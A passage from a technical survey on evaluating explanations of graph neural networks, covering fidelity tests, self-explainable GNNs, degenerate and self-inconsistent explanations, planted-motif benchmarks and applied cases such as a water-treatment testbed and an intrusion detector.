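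The datasets were BA-2Motifs, MUTAG, Benzene, MNISTbin, a molecular dataset called BBBP, and BA-HouseGrid, a synthetic task in which each graph contains either houses or grids. As reference points, Amara and colleagues used the known answer, its inverse and a random ranking. GInX-Eval put these in the expected order on BA-HouseGrid. Removing 10 per cent of the edges according to the known answer reduced accuracy sharply. With the random ranking, accuracy began to fall after 20 per cent of the edges were removed, and with the inverse it did not fall at all.

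The inverse ranking provides unusually direct evidence of the out-of-distribution problem. It removes background edges first, and the planted pattern covers only 6.5 per cent of the edges, so the pattern can remain complete even after 90 per cent of the edges are removed. The original model's accuracy still fell without fine-tuning, but it did not fall after fine-tuning. The remaining edges therefore contained enough information to determine the label, but the original model could not use it in a graph with so few edges.

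The scores separated good and bad explanations less well on the other datasets with a known answer than on Benzene. On those datasets, removing random edges hurt accuracy about as much as removing the known answer. Amara and colleagues suggest this is because a random selection includes a few of the correct edges, and other edges are correlated with them. On MUTAG, the fine-tuned model still reached 85 per cent accuracy with half the edges removed at random.

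Five explainers, including GradCAM, integrated gradients and PGExplainer, did worse than random, although the paper later lists PGExplainer among the methods that perform well. GNNExplainer did well on both scores. In the 2026 paper on NICE, Luo and colleagues ranked ten methods by how well they found the known answers on eight datasets, using a GIN. A saliency map, which is a gradient method, came fourth by ROC-AUC, ahead of GNNExplainer in ninth. The two studies measure different things, but the poor results Amara and colleagues found for gradient methods do not extend to every test.

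GInX-Eval measures whether the removed edges contain information about the true label that a GNN cannot recover from the rest of the graph. The original model may have relied on different information. Suppose a molecule contains two chemical groups that both indicate toxicity, and the original model uses only the first. Removing that group changes the original model's prediction, but fine-tuning can teach the model to use the second. The accuracy then recovers, and a correct explanation of the original model gets a low score. As with ROAR, the pattern of removed edges can also reveal the class, because the explainer decides which edges to remove from the training graphs.

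Amara and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They warn that when edges are correlated, a loss of information may not show until all of them are removed. They argue that only fine-tuning can separate the effect of missing information from that of an unfamiliar input. Because fine-tuning takes a lot of computation, they propose GInX-Eval as an occasional check on explainers and ground-truth explanations rather than as a routine score.

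### ProxyExplainer: a realistic graph around the subgraph

Chen and colleagues keep the original model and surround the explanation with new material. Their method, ProxyExplainer, uses this during the search for an explanation as well as to estimate what the explanation predicts:

1. A small network scores the edges, much as in PGExplainer, and selects a soft subgraph.
2. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, reconstructs the subgraph.
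3. A second, variational autoencoder adds random noise while it rebuilds the rest of the original graph.
4. The sum of the two results is the proxy graph. The original GNN runs on it, and its output stands in for the prediction from the subgraph.

Training alternates between the generator, which learns to make proxies that resemble the original graphs, and the network that selects the edges.

The proxies were structurally closer to the original graphs than the bare explanations were. On MUTAG, the summed structural distance from the original graphs was 1.03 for the known correct explanations and 0.32 for the proxies. On Alkane-Carbonyl, another set of molecules, it was 1.48 and 0.24.

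Chen and colleagues compared the edge scores with the known answers on six datasets, using a three-layer GCN. ProxyExplainer had the highest ROC-AUC on all six. On MUTAG it reached 0.98, compared with 0.83 for PGExplainer and 0.86 for MixupExplainer, which instead combines the explanation with part of a different graph. The gain on BA-2Motifs was smaller, from 0.91 to 0.94. ProxyExplainer led MixupExplainer in robust fidelity on MUTAG by only 0.003 for necessity and 0.001 for sufficiency.

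ProxyExplainer did worse in a later test. On the same collection of molecules, Luo and colleagues obtained an ROC-AUC of 0.66 for ProxyExplainer, against 0.86 for PGExplainer and 0.85 for a saliency map. Across their eight datasets, ProxyExplainer ranked fifth of ten methods by ROC-AUC and ninth by recall. They used a GIN instead of a GCN and were promoting a competing method, so the comparison does not refute the original results. It does show that a realistic proxy does not guarantee a better explanation.

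The more basic problem is that the model's output can come from the added material rather than the explanation. The second autoencoder receives everything outside the explanation, and its training loss compares the proxy with the original graph edge by edge. A generator that minimized this loss perfectly would restore the whole molecule whatever the explanation contained. If the explanation were three carbon atoms, the nitro group would be in the remainder, the generator would rebuild it, and the model would predict mutagenicity.

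Chen and colleagues argue that if the explanation contains the information about the label, changing the rest of the graph is unlikely to affect the prediction. This is reasonable for a correct explanation, but the method must also evaluate incorrect ones during its search. The noise and the penalty on the explanation's size make a complete restoration less likely, but still possible. A proxy's output therefore shows how the original model responds to the explanation together with a particular kind of background.

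### Reading a sufficiency test of the original model

None of these repairs changes the original model's output on the bare subgraph, so Model A still gives the nitro group a probability of 0.08. That output matters to someone who wants to use the subgraph in place of the whole input. If it differs from the output on the full graph, the subgraph has failed as a substitute, even though the failure is due to the model's unfamiliarity with such inputs.

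The same failure is inconclusive for someone who wants to know which part of the molecule the model relied on. Adding parts of the molecule back can help identify the cause. In model A, adding any 13 other atoms to the nitro group restores the mutagenic label, so the subgraph failed because it was too small. If only one particular ring restored the label, the explanation would have left out evidence the model used.

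A subgraph can pass the test even if the output does not depend on its content. Checking for this requires comparing the subgraph with other fragments of the same size. In model B, three carbon atoms pass as easily as the nitro group. Funke and colleagues found that an empty explanation preserved the predicted class for up to half the nodes in citation networks, which suggests that trained models can behave this way too.

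Comparing realistic molecules of the same size, with and without the nitro group, comes closest to separating the group from its surroundings. Both toy models give 0.88 with the group and 0.12 without it. This establishes the group's effect among ordinary molecules, even in model A, where the group alone cannot reproduce the prediction.

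## Models that choose their own subgraph

GNNExplainer and similar methods explain a finished model from the outside, so the model never had to work with the subgraphs they return. A self-explainable GNN makes the subgraph part of the prediction. A selector $e$ takes the whole graph $G$ and scores its edges or nodes, and a classifier $g$ predicts from the graph weighted by those scores:

$$f(G) = g(e(G)).$$

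A typical selector runs a GNN on the full graph and scores each edge from the vectors at its two ends, much as PGExplainer does, but the selector and the classifier train together. To keep explanations small, SMGNN uses a penalty that grows with the sum of the scores, GSAT uses one that grows as the scores move away from a preset value $r$, and DIR keeps a fixed fraction of the nodes.

This design seems to guarantee that the subgraph reproduces the model's output, since the classifier receives only $e(G)$ and running it on $e(G)$ again must give the same result. These inputs are also in distribution, because the classifier was trained on them. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) questioned this guarantee early on and found limitations in both the models and the measures of faithfulness.

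Soft scores are one weak point, because low-scoring edges still carry part of their messages. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GSAT's average edge score was 0.74 on BA-2Motifs and 0.44 on Mutagenicity. The ten highest-scoring edges alone form a much smaller graph than the one the classifier received. In CAL, another common design, the final classifier effectively receives the full graph at test time.

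Even with a hard mask, the selector can pass the label to the classifier through its choice of subgraph, because it has processed the whole graph. The subgraph itself may then be unrelated to the label.

If a user submits the extracted subgraph $R$ to the full model as a new input, the selector runs on it too, and the output is $g(e(R))$. The design guarantees only that $g(R)$ matches the original output.

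### Averaging predictions or averaging graphs

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?*, analyse what soft scores do to the prediction. They treat the score $\alpha_e$ as the probability that edge $e$ belongs to the explanation, independently of the other edges. The prediction should then be the classifier's average output over all possible subgraphs $S$:

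$$F(\alpha) = \sum_{S \subseteq G} g(S) \prod_{e \in S} \alpha_e \prod_{e \notin S} (1-\alpha_e).$$

This function is multilinear, meaning it is linear in each score when the others stay fixed. Computing it exactly requires running the classifier on every subgraph. Most models instead run the classifier once on the soft graph, which gives the output for the average graph rather than the average of the outputs over all subgraphs.

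Suppose the classifier's output is $\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the weights of two edges. This is 1 if both edges are present and 0 if either is missing. If each edge has a score of 0.5, both are present in a quarter of the sampled subgraphs, so $F$ is 0.25, but the soft graph gives 0. With scores of 0.9 the two values are 0.81 and 0.80, and with scores of 0 or 1 they are equal.

Chen and colleagues prove that the average output and the soft graph's output can also differ in a GNN without activation functions if it has more than one layer. The mismatch comes from walks that cross the same edge more than once. Products of different edges don't cause it, because the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. In the earlier two-layer example, node *v* had the output $ab\,x_u + b^2 x_v$. If $b$ is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, $b^2$ averages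 0.5, but the soft graph gives $0.5^2 = 0.25$. They add that, with two layers and a single output, the soft graph never gives more than the average, but a negative $x_v$ reverses the inequality in this example.

They define counterfactual fidelity to measure the consequences. A model has $(\delta,\epsilon)$-counterfactual fidelity if its predictions for two graphs differ by at least $\epsilon\delta$ whenever the graphs' true label distributions differ by at least $\delta$. For example, if every prediction is within 0.05 of the true distribution, the predictions for two graphs whose true distributions differ by at least 0.5 must differ by at least 0.4, so the model satisfies the definition with $\delta = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.8$. The definition does not involve the explanation, so a model whose predictions match the true distributions exactly satisfies it with $\epsilon = 1$, whatever subgraph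 it selects.

In practice, Chen and colleagues test whether the classifier's output depends on the explanation. They replace the selector's scores with random ones drawn from a distribution with a matching mean and spread, and run the classifier again. They then average the total variation distance between the new and original outputs, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in class probabilities. A large distance means that the output is sensitive to the scores, which is closer to necessity than to sufficiency. On BA-2Motifs and MUTAG, GSAT's distance was a third to a half of the distance they got by averaging the classifier's outputs over 10 or 100 sampled subgraphs.

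### Sampling subgraphs during training

Chen and colleagues propose two versions of a new model, GMT. One version, GMT-lin, applies the scores in only one round of message passing, which makes the output linear in the scores if the network has no activation functions. The other rounds use the unweighted graph, so messages still pass along edges with a score of zero. GMT-lin therefore loses the guarantee that the classifier receives only the explanation.

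GMT-sam draws $t$ hard subgraphs and averages the classifier's outputs. By Theorem 5.1, the error of this average with $C$ classes is at most $\epsilon C/2$ with probability at least $1 - e^{-t\epsilon^2/4}$. For two classes, about 1,200 subgraphs are needed to guarantee an error of at most 0.1 with 95 per cent probability.

Because so many runs take a lot of computation, GMT-sam then freezes the selector and trains a new classifier that needs only one run per graph. The theorem does not cover this new classifier, but the gain in accuracy depends on it. The table gives test accuracies in per cent on Spurious-Motif, a synthetic task in which the background also predicts the label during training, more strongly for larger $b$.

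| Model (GIN) | $b=0.5$ | $b=0.7$ | $b=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT, original classifier | 47.5 | 43.6 | 45.4 |
| GSAT, new classifier | 46.5 | 45.1 | 47.8 |
| GMT-sam, original classifier | 46.9 | 48.8 | 46.8 |
| GMT-sam, new classifier | 60.1 | 54.3 | 55.8 |

A new classifier barely improves GSAT, so sampling probably produced a better selector. The edge rankings support this. At $b=0.5$, the ROC-AUC for the planted motif was 85.5 per cent for GMT-sam and 74.5 for GSAT. At $b=0.9$, it was 73.5 for GMT-sam and 65.3 for GSAT, but GMT-lin was higher than both at 80.6.

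### Explanations that only encode the label

A selector that samples hard subgraphs can still encode the label in its choice. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation degenerate if it encodes the label but is unrelated to how the model infers the label.

Their main example is a synthetic dataset called RBGV. Each graph contains red and blue nodes, and the label is positive if the blue nodes outnumber the red ones. Each graph also contains one isolated green node and one isolated violet node, which don't affect the label. A selector can count the red and blue nodes, then return the violet node for a positive graph and the green node for a negative one. The classifier only has to map violet to positive and green to negative. The model is perfectly accurate, but its explanations never include a red or blue node. Swapping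 green and violet in both the selector and the classifier gives an equally accurate model in which each node explains the opposite label.

Running the classifier on the violet node reproduces the full model's output exactly, but the violet node is useless for predicting how that output changes when the input changes. In a graph with three blue nodes and two red ones, if each of these five nodes is deleted with probability 0.5, the model's output falls from 1 to 0 half the time. A surrogate with its mask fixed on the violet node always gives 1, so the mean squared gap between the two changes in output is 0.5, the same as for a constant surrogate.

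Theorem 1 shows that common training losses allow such solutions. It assumes that every graph contains the same anchor set, which has one node for each class. It also assumes that the graph determines the label, the mask is hard and the explanation is not empty. Under these conditions, GSAT, CAL, SMGNN, GMT-lin and LRI (a relative of GSAT for geometric data) can all reach the lowest possible expected loss with explanations drawn only from the anchor set.

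The proof assigns one anchor node $z_y$ to each label $y$. The selector predicts the label and returns $z_y$, and the classifier maps $z_y$ back to $y$, so the prediction error is zero. In SMGNN, selecting one node out of $|V|$ gives a size penalty of $\lambda/|V|$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty's strength. This is the smallest penalty for any non-empty explanation. With $\lambda=1$ and 20 nodes, the penalty is 0.05 for the anchor node and 0.25 for a five-node motif that actually determines the label. In GSAT, a node with the preset score $r$ adds no penalty and a node with a score of 1 adds $-\lambda\log r$, so selecting a single node again gives the smallest penalty.

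The size penalty that favours trivial explanations therefore also favours degenerate ones. The theorem shows only that these solutions are optimal, and training may still reach a different solution. An appendix extends the analysis from single nodes to larger subgraphs.

### Tests that miss degenerate explanations

Azzolin and colleagues tested which measures detect the problem on models they had deliberately made to produce degenerate explanations. Most of these models were about as accurate as ordinary ones. A sufficiency measure rejects an explanation if at least one of 50 perturbations changes the predicted label. A necessity measure rejects it if at least one perturbation leaves the label unchanged.

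Several measures rejected almost none of the explanations on at least one dataset. They include Fid-, Fid+, robust Fid-, counterfactual fidelity, and a score that replaces everything outside the explanation with part of another graph.

RBGV shows how this happens. Robust Fid- removes only edges, so the numbers of red and blue nodes stay the same. Under ordinary Fid-, if the explanation is just the green node, the remaining graph has no red or blue nodes. Blue nodes still do not outnumber red ones, so the selector returns the green node again and the label stays negative.

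Azzolin and colleagues propose the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), which looks for the largest change in output over all graphs between the explanation and the full graph:

$$\text{EST}(R,G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\bigl(f(G), f(G')\bigr).$$

For the green node, one such graph contains the violet node and all the blue nodes but no red ones, which changes the label to positive. If $d$ compares labels, an EST of zero means the explanation contains a prime implicant.

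In practice, EST cannot check every graph, so passing it does not prove that an explanation is sufficient. With 20 nodes outside the explanation, there are over a million candidate graphs, and 50 samples cover about 0.005 per cent of them. Even so, EST rejected about half or more of the deliberately degenerate explanations in every setting. In one test, using more samples raised its rejection rate to about 65 per cent, while the other measures levelled off at about 17 per cent or did not improve.

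Azzolin and colleagues acknowledge that the test can reject a good explanation because one of the intermediate graphs is out of distribution, and they accept this in order to catch more bad ones. They also acknowledge that the test does not account for redundancy, so an explanation consisting of the whole graph always passes.

### Degenerate explanations without manipulation

Azzolin and colleagues also trained GSAT, DIR and SMGNN with their normal losses, choosing settings that favour small explanations. The table gives each model's accuracy and the share of its explanations that each measure rejected, in per cent. MNISTsp consists of handwritten digits converted to graphs. SST2P consists of sentences labelled by sentiment, each with a comma and a full stop added as isolated nodes.

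| Dataset and model | Accuracy | EST | Fid- | Robust Fid- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV, GSAT | 100.0 | 59.3 | 12.0 | 6.2 |
| RBGV, DIR | 98.0 | 70.2 | 27.7 | 30.3 |
| RBGV, SMGNN | 98.9 | 86.8 | 54.1 | 77.6 |
| MNISTsp, GSAT | 94.7 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| MNISTsp, SMGNN | 86.8 | 99.5 | 68.9 | 95.5 |
| MUTAG, GSAT | 80.6 | 64.5 | 50.7 | 36.8 |
| MUTAG, SMGNN | 77.9 | 75.2 | 61.9 | 50.3 |
| SST2P, GSAT | 84.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
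| SST2P, DIR | 82.5 | 49.5 | 37.8 | 14.4 |
| SST2P, SMGNN | 83.0 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 4.4 |

In the clearest cases, a reader can see that the selected nodes are irrelevant. On RBGV, DIR and SMGNN highlighted green and violet nodes. On MNISTsp, SMGNN highlighted background pixels, and its ROC-AUC for the digit was 43 per cent, worse than chance. On SST2P, DIR highlighted punctuation and common function words. Theorem 1 does not cover DIR, so the problem is not limited to the models in the theorem's scope.

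The MUTAG results are harder to interpret. GSAT and SMGNN highlighted single atoms that are only weakly related to the label, but some of the rejections may occur because the models handle incomplete molecules badly.

Other models gave sensible explanations. GSAT selected the digits on MNISTsp, and SMGNN selected emotional words on SST2P. But GSAT's perfect scores on SST2P are uninformative because it selected the entire graph.

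Fid- also depended heavily on the random seed. The standard deviation of Fid-'s rejection rate for SMGNN on RBGV was 45 percentage points, so the same design could look faithful in one training run and unfaithful in another.

For DIR, Azzolin and colleagues cut the fraction of nodes kept from 50 to 1 per cent on RBGV, and from 60 to 10 per cent on SST2P. The experiment shows that degenerate explanations can arise without anyone planting them, but not how often they arise under default settings. However, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, found that a weak size penalty leaves redundant edges in the explanation, which causes models trained with different random seeds to give different explanations.

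### Running the model on its own explanation

A single model's selector may also return a different explanation when its first explanation is submitted as a new input. *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (Tai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) calls this self-inconsistency and measures it as the absolute difference between the scores from a first pass on the full graph and those from a second pass on the graph weighted by the first scores.

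They argue that a faithful explanation must be self-consistent, but this does not follow if faithful means that the output stays the same. The selector could return two edges in the first pass and only one of them in the second, and the classifier could give the same output for both. With hard masks, a self-consistent explanation does keep the output the same, because the classifier receives the same subgraph both times. But a degenerate explanation can also be self-consistent. In the RBGV example, the selector returns the green node when it runs on the green node alone.

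Tai, Liu and colleagues trace self-inconsistency to message passing. The selector computes an edge's score from the vectors of its end nodes, which depend on messages from their neighbours. The mask changes the weights of those messages in the second pass, so the score can change too. Suppose an edge's score is $\sigma(s-2)$, where $s$ is the weighted sum of three messages, each equal to 1. In the first pass every weight is 1, so $s$ is 3 and the score is $\sigma(1) = 0.73$. If the first pass gives the edges carrying those messages weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, then in the second pass $s$ is 1.5 and the score drops to $\sigma(-0.5) = 0.38$.

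On BA-2Motifs, the edges of the planted motif kept almost the same scores, and most of the changes occurred in a subset of the other edges. Tai, Liu and colleagues hypothesise that some edges score consistently high or low because of features of their own end nodes, while the scores of the rest depend on their surroundings.

To test this, Tai, Liu and colleagues correlated each edge's change in score with the average change in its neighbours. As they strengthened SMGNN's size penalty, the correlation rose for motif edges and eventually exceeded the correlation for the other edges. Accuracy fell from about 95–97 per cent to 81 per cent. They interpret this to mean that the penalty became so strict that even important edges lost their stable signal. The correlation fits the hypothesis but does not prove it, since neighbouring edges influence one another. They also say that their analysis is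 not a rigorous causal proof.

They show the size of the score changes only in plots, but they report how often the model's label on its explanation differs from its label on the full graph. The table gives this percentage for BA-2Motifs, with three types of GNN inside each model. GAT here means a model that scores edges by attention and has no size penalty. GatedGCN is a convolutional network with trained gates on its messages.

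| Model | GIN | GraphSAGE | GatedGCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 2.5 | 12.8 | 18.5 |
| CAL | 17.1 | 28.7 | 30.9 |
| SMGNN | 0.5 | 28.1 | 26.7 |
| GSAT | 0.0 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

On a simple two-class task, some of these models change their label on more than a quarter of the graphs. The rates are lower on Benzene, between 1.1 and 6.2 per cent. Rates also vary a lot between training runs, and CAL's average of 17.1 per cent has a standard deviation of 17.2 percentage points.

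### Correcting unstable scores

Tai, Liu and colleagues propose a correction called Self-Denoising, which lowers the scores of unstable edges. If $m$ is an edge's score in the first pass and $\Delta s$ is the absolute change in the second, the corrected score is

$$\tilde{m} = \max\bigl(0,\ (1-\eta\,\Delta s)\,m\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose an irrelevant edge goes from 0.80 to 0.30 and a relevant one from 0.70 to 0.68. With $\eta=1$, their corrected scores are 0.40 and about 0.69, so the relevant edge now ranks first. Any $\eta$ above 0.26 is enough to reverse the order.

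The correction changes the weighted graph, so the classifier has to predict again and may give a different output. Tai, Liu and colleagues limit the change in two ways. One limit multiplies the sum below by the largest gradient of the output with respect to any edge weight, but its proof uses a first-order approximation and is reliable only for small corrections. The other applies to hard masks $X$ and $\tilde{X}$, drawn at random with the original and corrected scores as probabilities:

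$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}f(G \odot \tilde{X}) - \mathbb{E}f(G \odot X)\,\bigr| \le \eta \sum_{e} m_e\,\Delta s_e.$$

This inequality holds exactly for a two-class model that outputs a probability, but it is often too loose to be useful. If 50 edges each have a score of 0.5 and change by 0.1, the sum is 2.5. With $\eta=1$, the limit is also 2.5, although a probability cannot change by more than 1. To guarantee a change of at most 0.1, $\eta$ would have to be 0.04, while Tai, Liu and colleagues suggest defaults of 0.5 or 1. The inequality also concerns averages over sampled subgraphs, the quantity that Chen and colleagues analysed, whereas these models use a single soft mask at test time.

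In experiments with GIN, Self-Denoising raised the ROC-AUC against the known answers in all 16 combinations of model and dataset, by up to 3.9 percentage points. It added 4 to 6 per cent to the computing time, whereas combining the explanations of five separately trained models added about 400 per cent.

It did not reliably help the explanation reproduce the label. The share of changed labels fell from 2.1 to 1.1 per cent for SMGNN on Benzene, but rose from 0.4 to 1.2 per cent for GAT on Mutagenicity and from 6.2 to 14.8 per cent for CAL with GraphSAGE on Benzene. Tai, Liu and colleagues attribute CAL's results to its final classifier, which uses the full graph at test time. Lowering the scores may then only make the classifier's input less familiar, without removing the evidence behind the prediction. They also point out that redundant explanations score better on this measure, and rely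 mainly on the known answers.

Self-consistency can also be a training goal. Tai, Zhong and colleagues freeze the GNN that computes the node vectors, then fine-tune the selector and classifier with an extra loss equal to the difference between the two passes. For CAL on BA-2Motifs, this reduced the share of changed labels from 17.1 per cent to zero. The share also fell to zero for GAT on Mutagenicity, but only because the average edge score rose to 99.99 per cent, so the explanation was practically the whole molecule. The ROC-AUC fell from 91.7 to 81.8 per cent. Adding a size penalty reduced the average edge score to 9.6 per cent and raised the ROC-AUC to 98.3 per cent, with the label changing for 0.6 per cent of the molecules.

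## Tests against planted answers and reports from applied systems

The makers of datasets such as BA-2Motifs plant a known answer in the graphs. A generator builds random graphs, adds a small pattern (a motif) to some or all of them, and sets each label according to the motif. Researchers then train a GNN on the graphs, explain its predictions, and score how closely the top-ranked edges match the motif.

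Suppose a graph has 26 edges, six of which form a planted house motif. An explainer ranks five of the house edges first, then ten other edges, then the last house edge. Its top six edges include five of the six correct ones, and its ROC-AUC is 0.92 because a house edge outranks a non-house edge in 110 of the 120 possible pairs. Both scores are computed without running the GNN on the selected edges, so they don't measure whether those edges reproduce its output.

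### When the model uses other evidence

A model can label every graph correctly without using the motif as its designers intended. In *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026) cite Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) for the point that a dataset may contain spurious correlations that are enough for a GNN to predict well.

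A hypothetical model for BA-2Motifs answers "house" if the graph contains a triangle and "ring" otherwise. If triangles occur only in the roofs of the houses, the model is always right. The three roof edges reproduce its "house" prediction, but they are only half of the planted answer, so a faithful explanation gets less than a perfect score. For a graph with a ring, an explanation that highlights the five ring edges gets a perfect score, although deleting the ring would not change the prediction. The model predicts "ring" because the graph has no triangle, and no subgraph can show that absence.

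Either kind of mismatch can occur in a model with perfect accuracy, so accuracy alone does not justify treating the motif as the right explanation. The checkpoint test by Wang and colleagues showed that explanations can score highly even when the model is not competent. The scores also vary between implementations. When Wang and colleagues retrained a model on BA-Shapes, GNNExplainer reached a ROC-AUC of 99 per cent, compared with the 92.5 per cent that Ying and colleagues reported.

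Even a carefully generated dataset can contain clues to a graph's class besides the planted motif. Zhang and colleagues generated two datasets of 750 graphs each, TRIANGLE and PENTAGON, named after their motifs. To make a graph without the motif, they built a graph that contained it and then deleted one edge from every copy of the motif. This keeps the two classes similar, but a graph that started with 12 separate triangles ends up with 12 fewer edges. A GNN might learn to classify graphs by their average number of edges per node instead of by whether they contain triangles.

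A planted answer is therefore a fair standard for an explainer only if separate evidence shows that the model relies on the motif. One way to look for this evidence is to change the motif and its surroundings separately and see whether the prediction changes. In the made-up model, deleting one of the house's walls would leave the label unchanged, which would show that the model ignores the walls.

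Zhang and colleagues discarded real molecules whose labels conflicted with the expected chemical groups. The remaining labels are consistent with those groups, but a model trained on them may still use other features.

### Training a new model with the explanation

Zhang and colleagues propose to test an explanation by using it to train another model. If it identifies what really determines the label, they argue, the new model should cope better with graphs unlike its training data. The procedure has five steps:

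1. Train a GNN on one part of the data and run an explainer on it.
2. Keep the top 30 per cent of nodes in each graph, and find the connected pattern that occurs most often among them.
3. Mark every occurrence of this pattern in the positive graphs, and treat the unmarked nodes as irrelevant.
4. Train a new GNN with a penalty for responding to irrelevant nodes.
5. Compare its accuracy on different kinds of graphs with that of an ordinary GNN.

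The loss in the fourth step is

$$-\sum_c y_c \log \hat{y}_c + \lambda \sum_v \Bigl(a_v \sum_c \nabla_v \log \hat{y}_c\Bigr)^2,$$

where $y_c$ is the true label, $\hat{y}_c$ the predicted probability of class $c$, and $a_v$ is 1 for an irrelevant node and 0 otherwise. The second term pushes the gradient towards zero at irrelevant nodes. The new GNN still receives the whole graph, so this is a weaker constraint than training on the subgraph alone.

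The Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS) is the relative gain in balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies. A rise from 0.70 to 0.77 gives an EGS of 10 per cent.

The experiment used TRIANGLE, PENTAGON and two sets of molecules, MUTAG and Fluoride-Carbonyl. Zhang and colleagues divided each dataset into four groups by a property such as the number of motifs or the molecular weight. They trained on one group at a time and tested on the others. With eight explainers, four GNN architectures and repeated training runs, this came to 11,200 models.

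The first test used the known answers in place of an explainer's output. For GATs, all 32 scores in the results table are positive, ranging from 0.01 to 10.58 per cent. Each score is the highest of the results across the other three groups. If the guidance had no effect and the three results were independent, the highest would still be positive seven times out of eight. Chance alone would rarely make all 32 scores positive, but choosing the highest result inflates every score. GINs did worse with guidance in two of the four Fluoride-Carbonyl groups.

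The explainers did worse than the known answers. With MUTAG divided by molecular weight, most explainers improved the new model, but by much less than the known answers did. Input×Gradient, which multiplies each feature by its gradient, made the new model worse in two of the four groups.

On TRIANGLE, many explainers scored zero. Zhang and colleagues trace this to the second step, which often reduced the explanations to a path of three nodes. Such paths occur throughout the graphs, so every node counted as relevant and there was nothing to penalize. The zeros result from how the procedure extracts a pattern, so they are weak evidence about the explainers.

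EGS measures whether an explainer's most common pattern helps a second model predict the true label under new conditions. It never runs the original model on the subgraph. If the original model relies on a pattern that predicts the label only for light molecules, a faithful explanation will highlight that pattern. The second model may then learn it and fail on heavy molecules, which gives the faithful explanation a low score.

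### One comparison across many tasks

Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, use no planted answers. They argue that a model may have learned patterns that differ from human labels, and that an explanation should reflect the model's behaviour. They compared eight explainers on five datasets, including Cora and BA-Shapes, with one task about nodes and one about edges for each dataset. The models were two-layer GCNs and GATs. They explained 100 predictions per task over many repeated runs, which produced about two million explanations.

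Their measure of faithfulness, pertinence, compares the explainer's ranking with random ones. It deletes edges from the graph one at a time in the order of the ranking, until the prediction changes or 100 edges are gone. It then does the same in random order. If $C(k)$ is the model's output after $k$ deletions and $K$ is the number of deletions, the score against one random order is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\bigl[C_{\text{explainer}}(k) < C_{\text{random}}(k)\bigr].$$

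The final score is an average over 30 to 100 random orders. The table gives the results for edges, where higher is better. Regression tasks predict a number instead of a class. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output back through the network in shares.

| Explainer | Node classification | Node regression | Edge classification | Edge regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
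| Input×Gradient | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Saliency map | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| GraphMask | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

Nerini and colleagues recommend Input×Gradient as the default because it is nearly as pertinent as integrated gradients and much faster. In the EGS test, the same method sometimes made new models worse. These findings are compatible because a method can rank the edges a model uses and still be a poor guide to what determines the label.

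Although GNNExplainer did well on features in node classification, with a pertinence of 0.90, its edge rankings were close to random by this measure. GNNExplainer trains its mask with gradients that pass through the model, so Nerini and colleagues are wrong to attribute this weakness to a lack of access to the model's internals and a reliance on random perturbations. A more likely reason is that pertinence, like Fid+, measures necessity, which GNNExplainer does not optimise for.

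A pertinence score below 0.5 does not necessarily mean that a ranking is worse than random, because ties count against the explainer. If no deletion affects the output, the pertinence is 0. The measure also ignores the size of a difference, so a lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 0.5. In node classification, changing the prediction took an average of 37 deletions with integrated gradients and 43 with GNNExplainer, a much smaller gap than their pertinence scores suggest.

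Nerini and colleagues do not run the model on the top-ranked edges alone, so even a score of 1.00 does not show whether those edges would reproduce the model's output on the full graph. The comparison also excludes PGExplainer and SubgraphX, because it included only methods that have an open-source licence and score both edges and features on every type of task.

### Three attacks on a water-treatment system

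Wang and colleagues applied their walk-based surrogate, KEC, to data from a water-treatment testbed. The data cover 51 sensors and actuators over 11 days, during which researchers tampered with individual devices. A GNN predicts each device's next reading from its last five. If a reading differs too much from the prediction, the system raises an alarm and identifies the device with the largest difference.

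KEC, a saliency map and soft GNNExplainer were compared on three attacks. In the first, the attacker faked a pressure sensor's readings to trigger the plant's cleaning cycle repeatedly. The GNN wrongly identified pump P601 as the device under attack. KEC's explanation showed positive influence along a path from the pressure sensor to P602, the pump that controls the cleaning cycle, and then to P601. An operator who followed this path back from P601 would have reached the sensor.

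The other two attacks both set the same flow meter to zero. Wang and colleagues expected similar explanations and were surprised that the saliency map gave inconsistent ones. But a saliency map depends on the current readings as well as the type of attack, so the two explanations could differ without either being wrong. GNNExplainer marked almost everything as important. It showed no negative influences, because a soft mask cannot represent a device that lowers the output.

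This illustration uses three cases, judged by eye. Wang and colleagues did not measure sufficiency, test the explanations by removing edges, or calculate general unfaithfulness on these data. They chose a visual comparison because many explainers, including GNNExplainer, were designed for classification, but they could still have compared KEC with the saliency map numerically. They also did not test how the unusual readings during an attack affect the explanations. The only numerical support for preferring KEC here therefore comes from the earlier measurements on citation networks.

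### One intrusion, with numbers

*PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025) reports figures both for removing the explanation from the graph and for keeping only the explanation. Its system explains alerts from KAIROS, an intrusion detector that turns a computer's activity log into a graph. The nodes are processes, files and network connections, and each edge is an event, such as a process writing to a file. A GNN predicts the type of each event, and KAIROS treats events with a high prediction error as suspicious.

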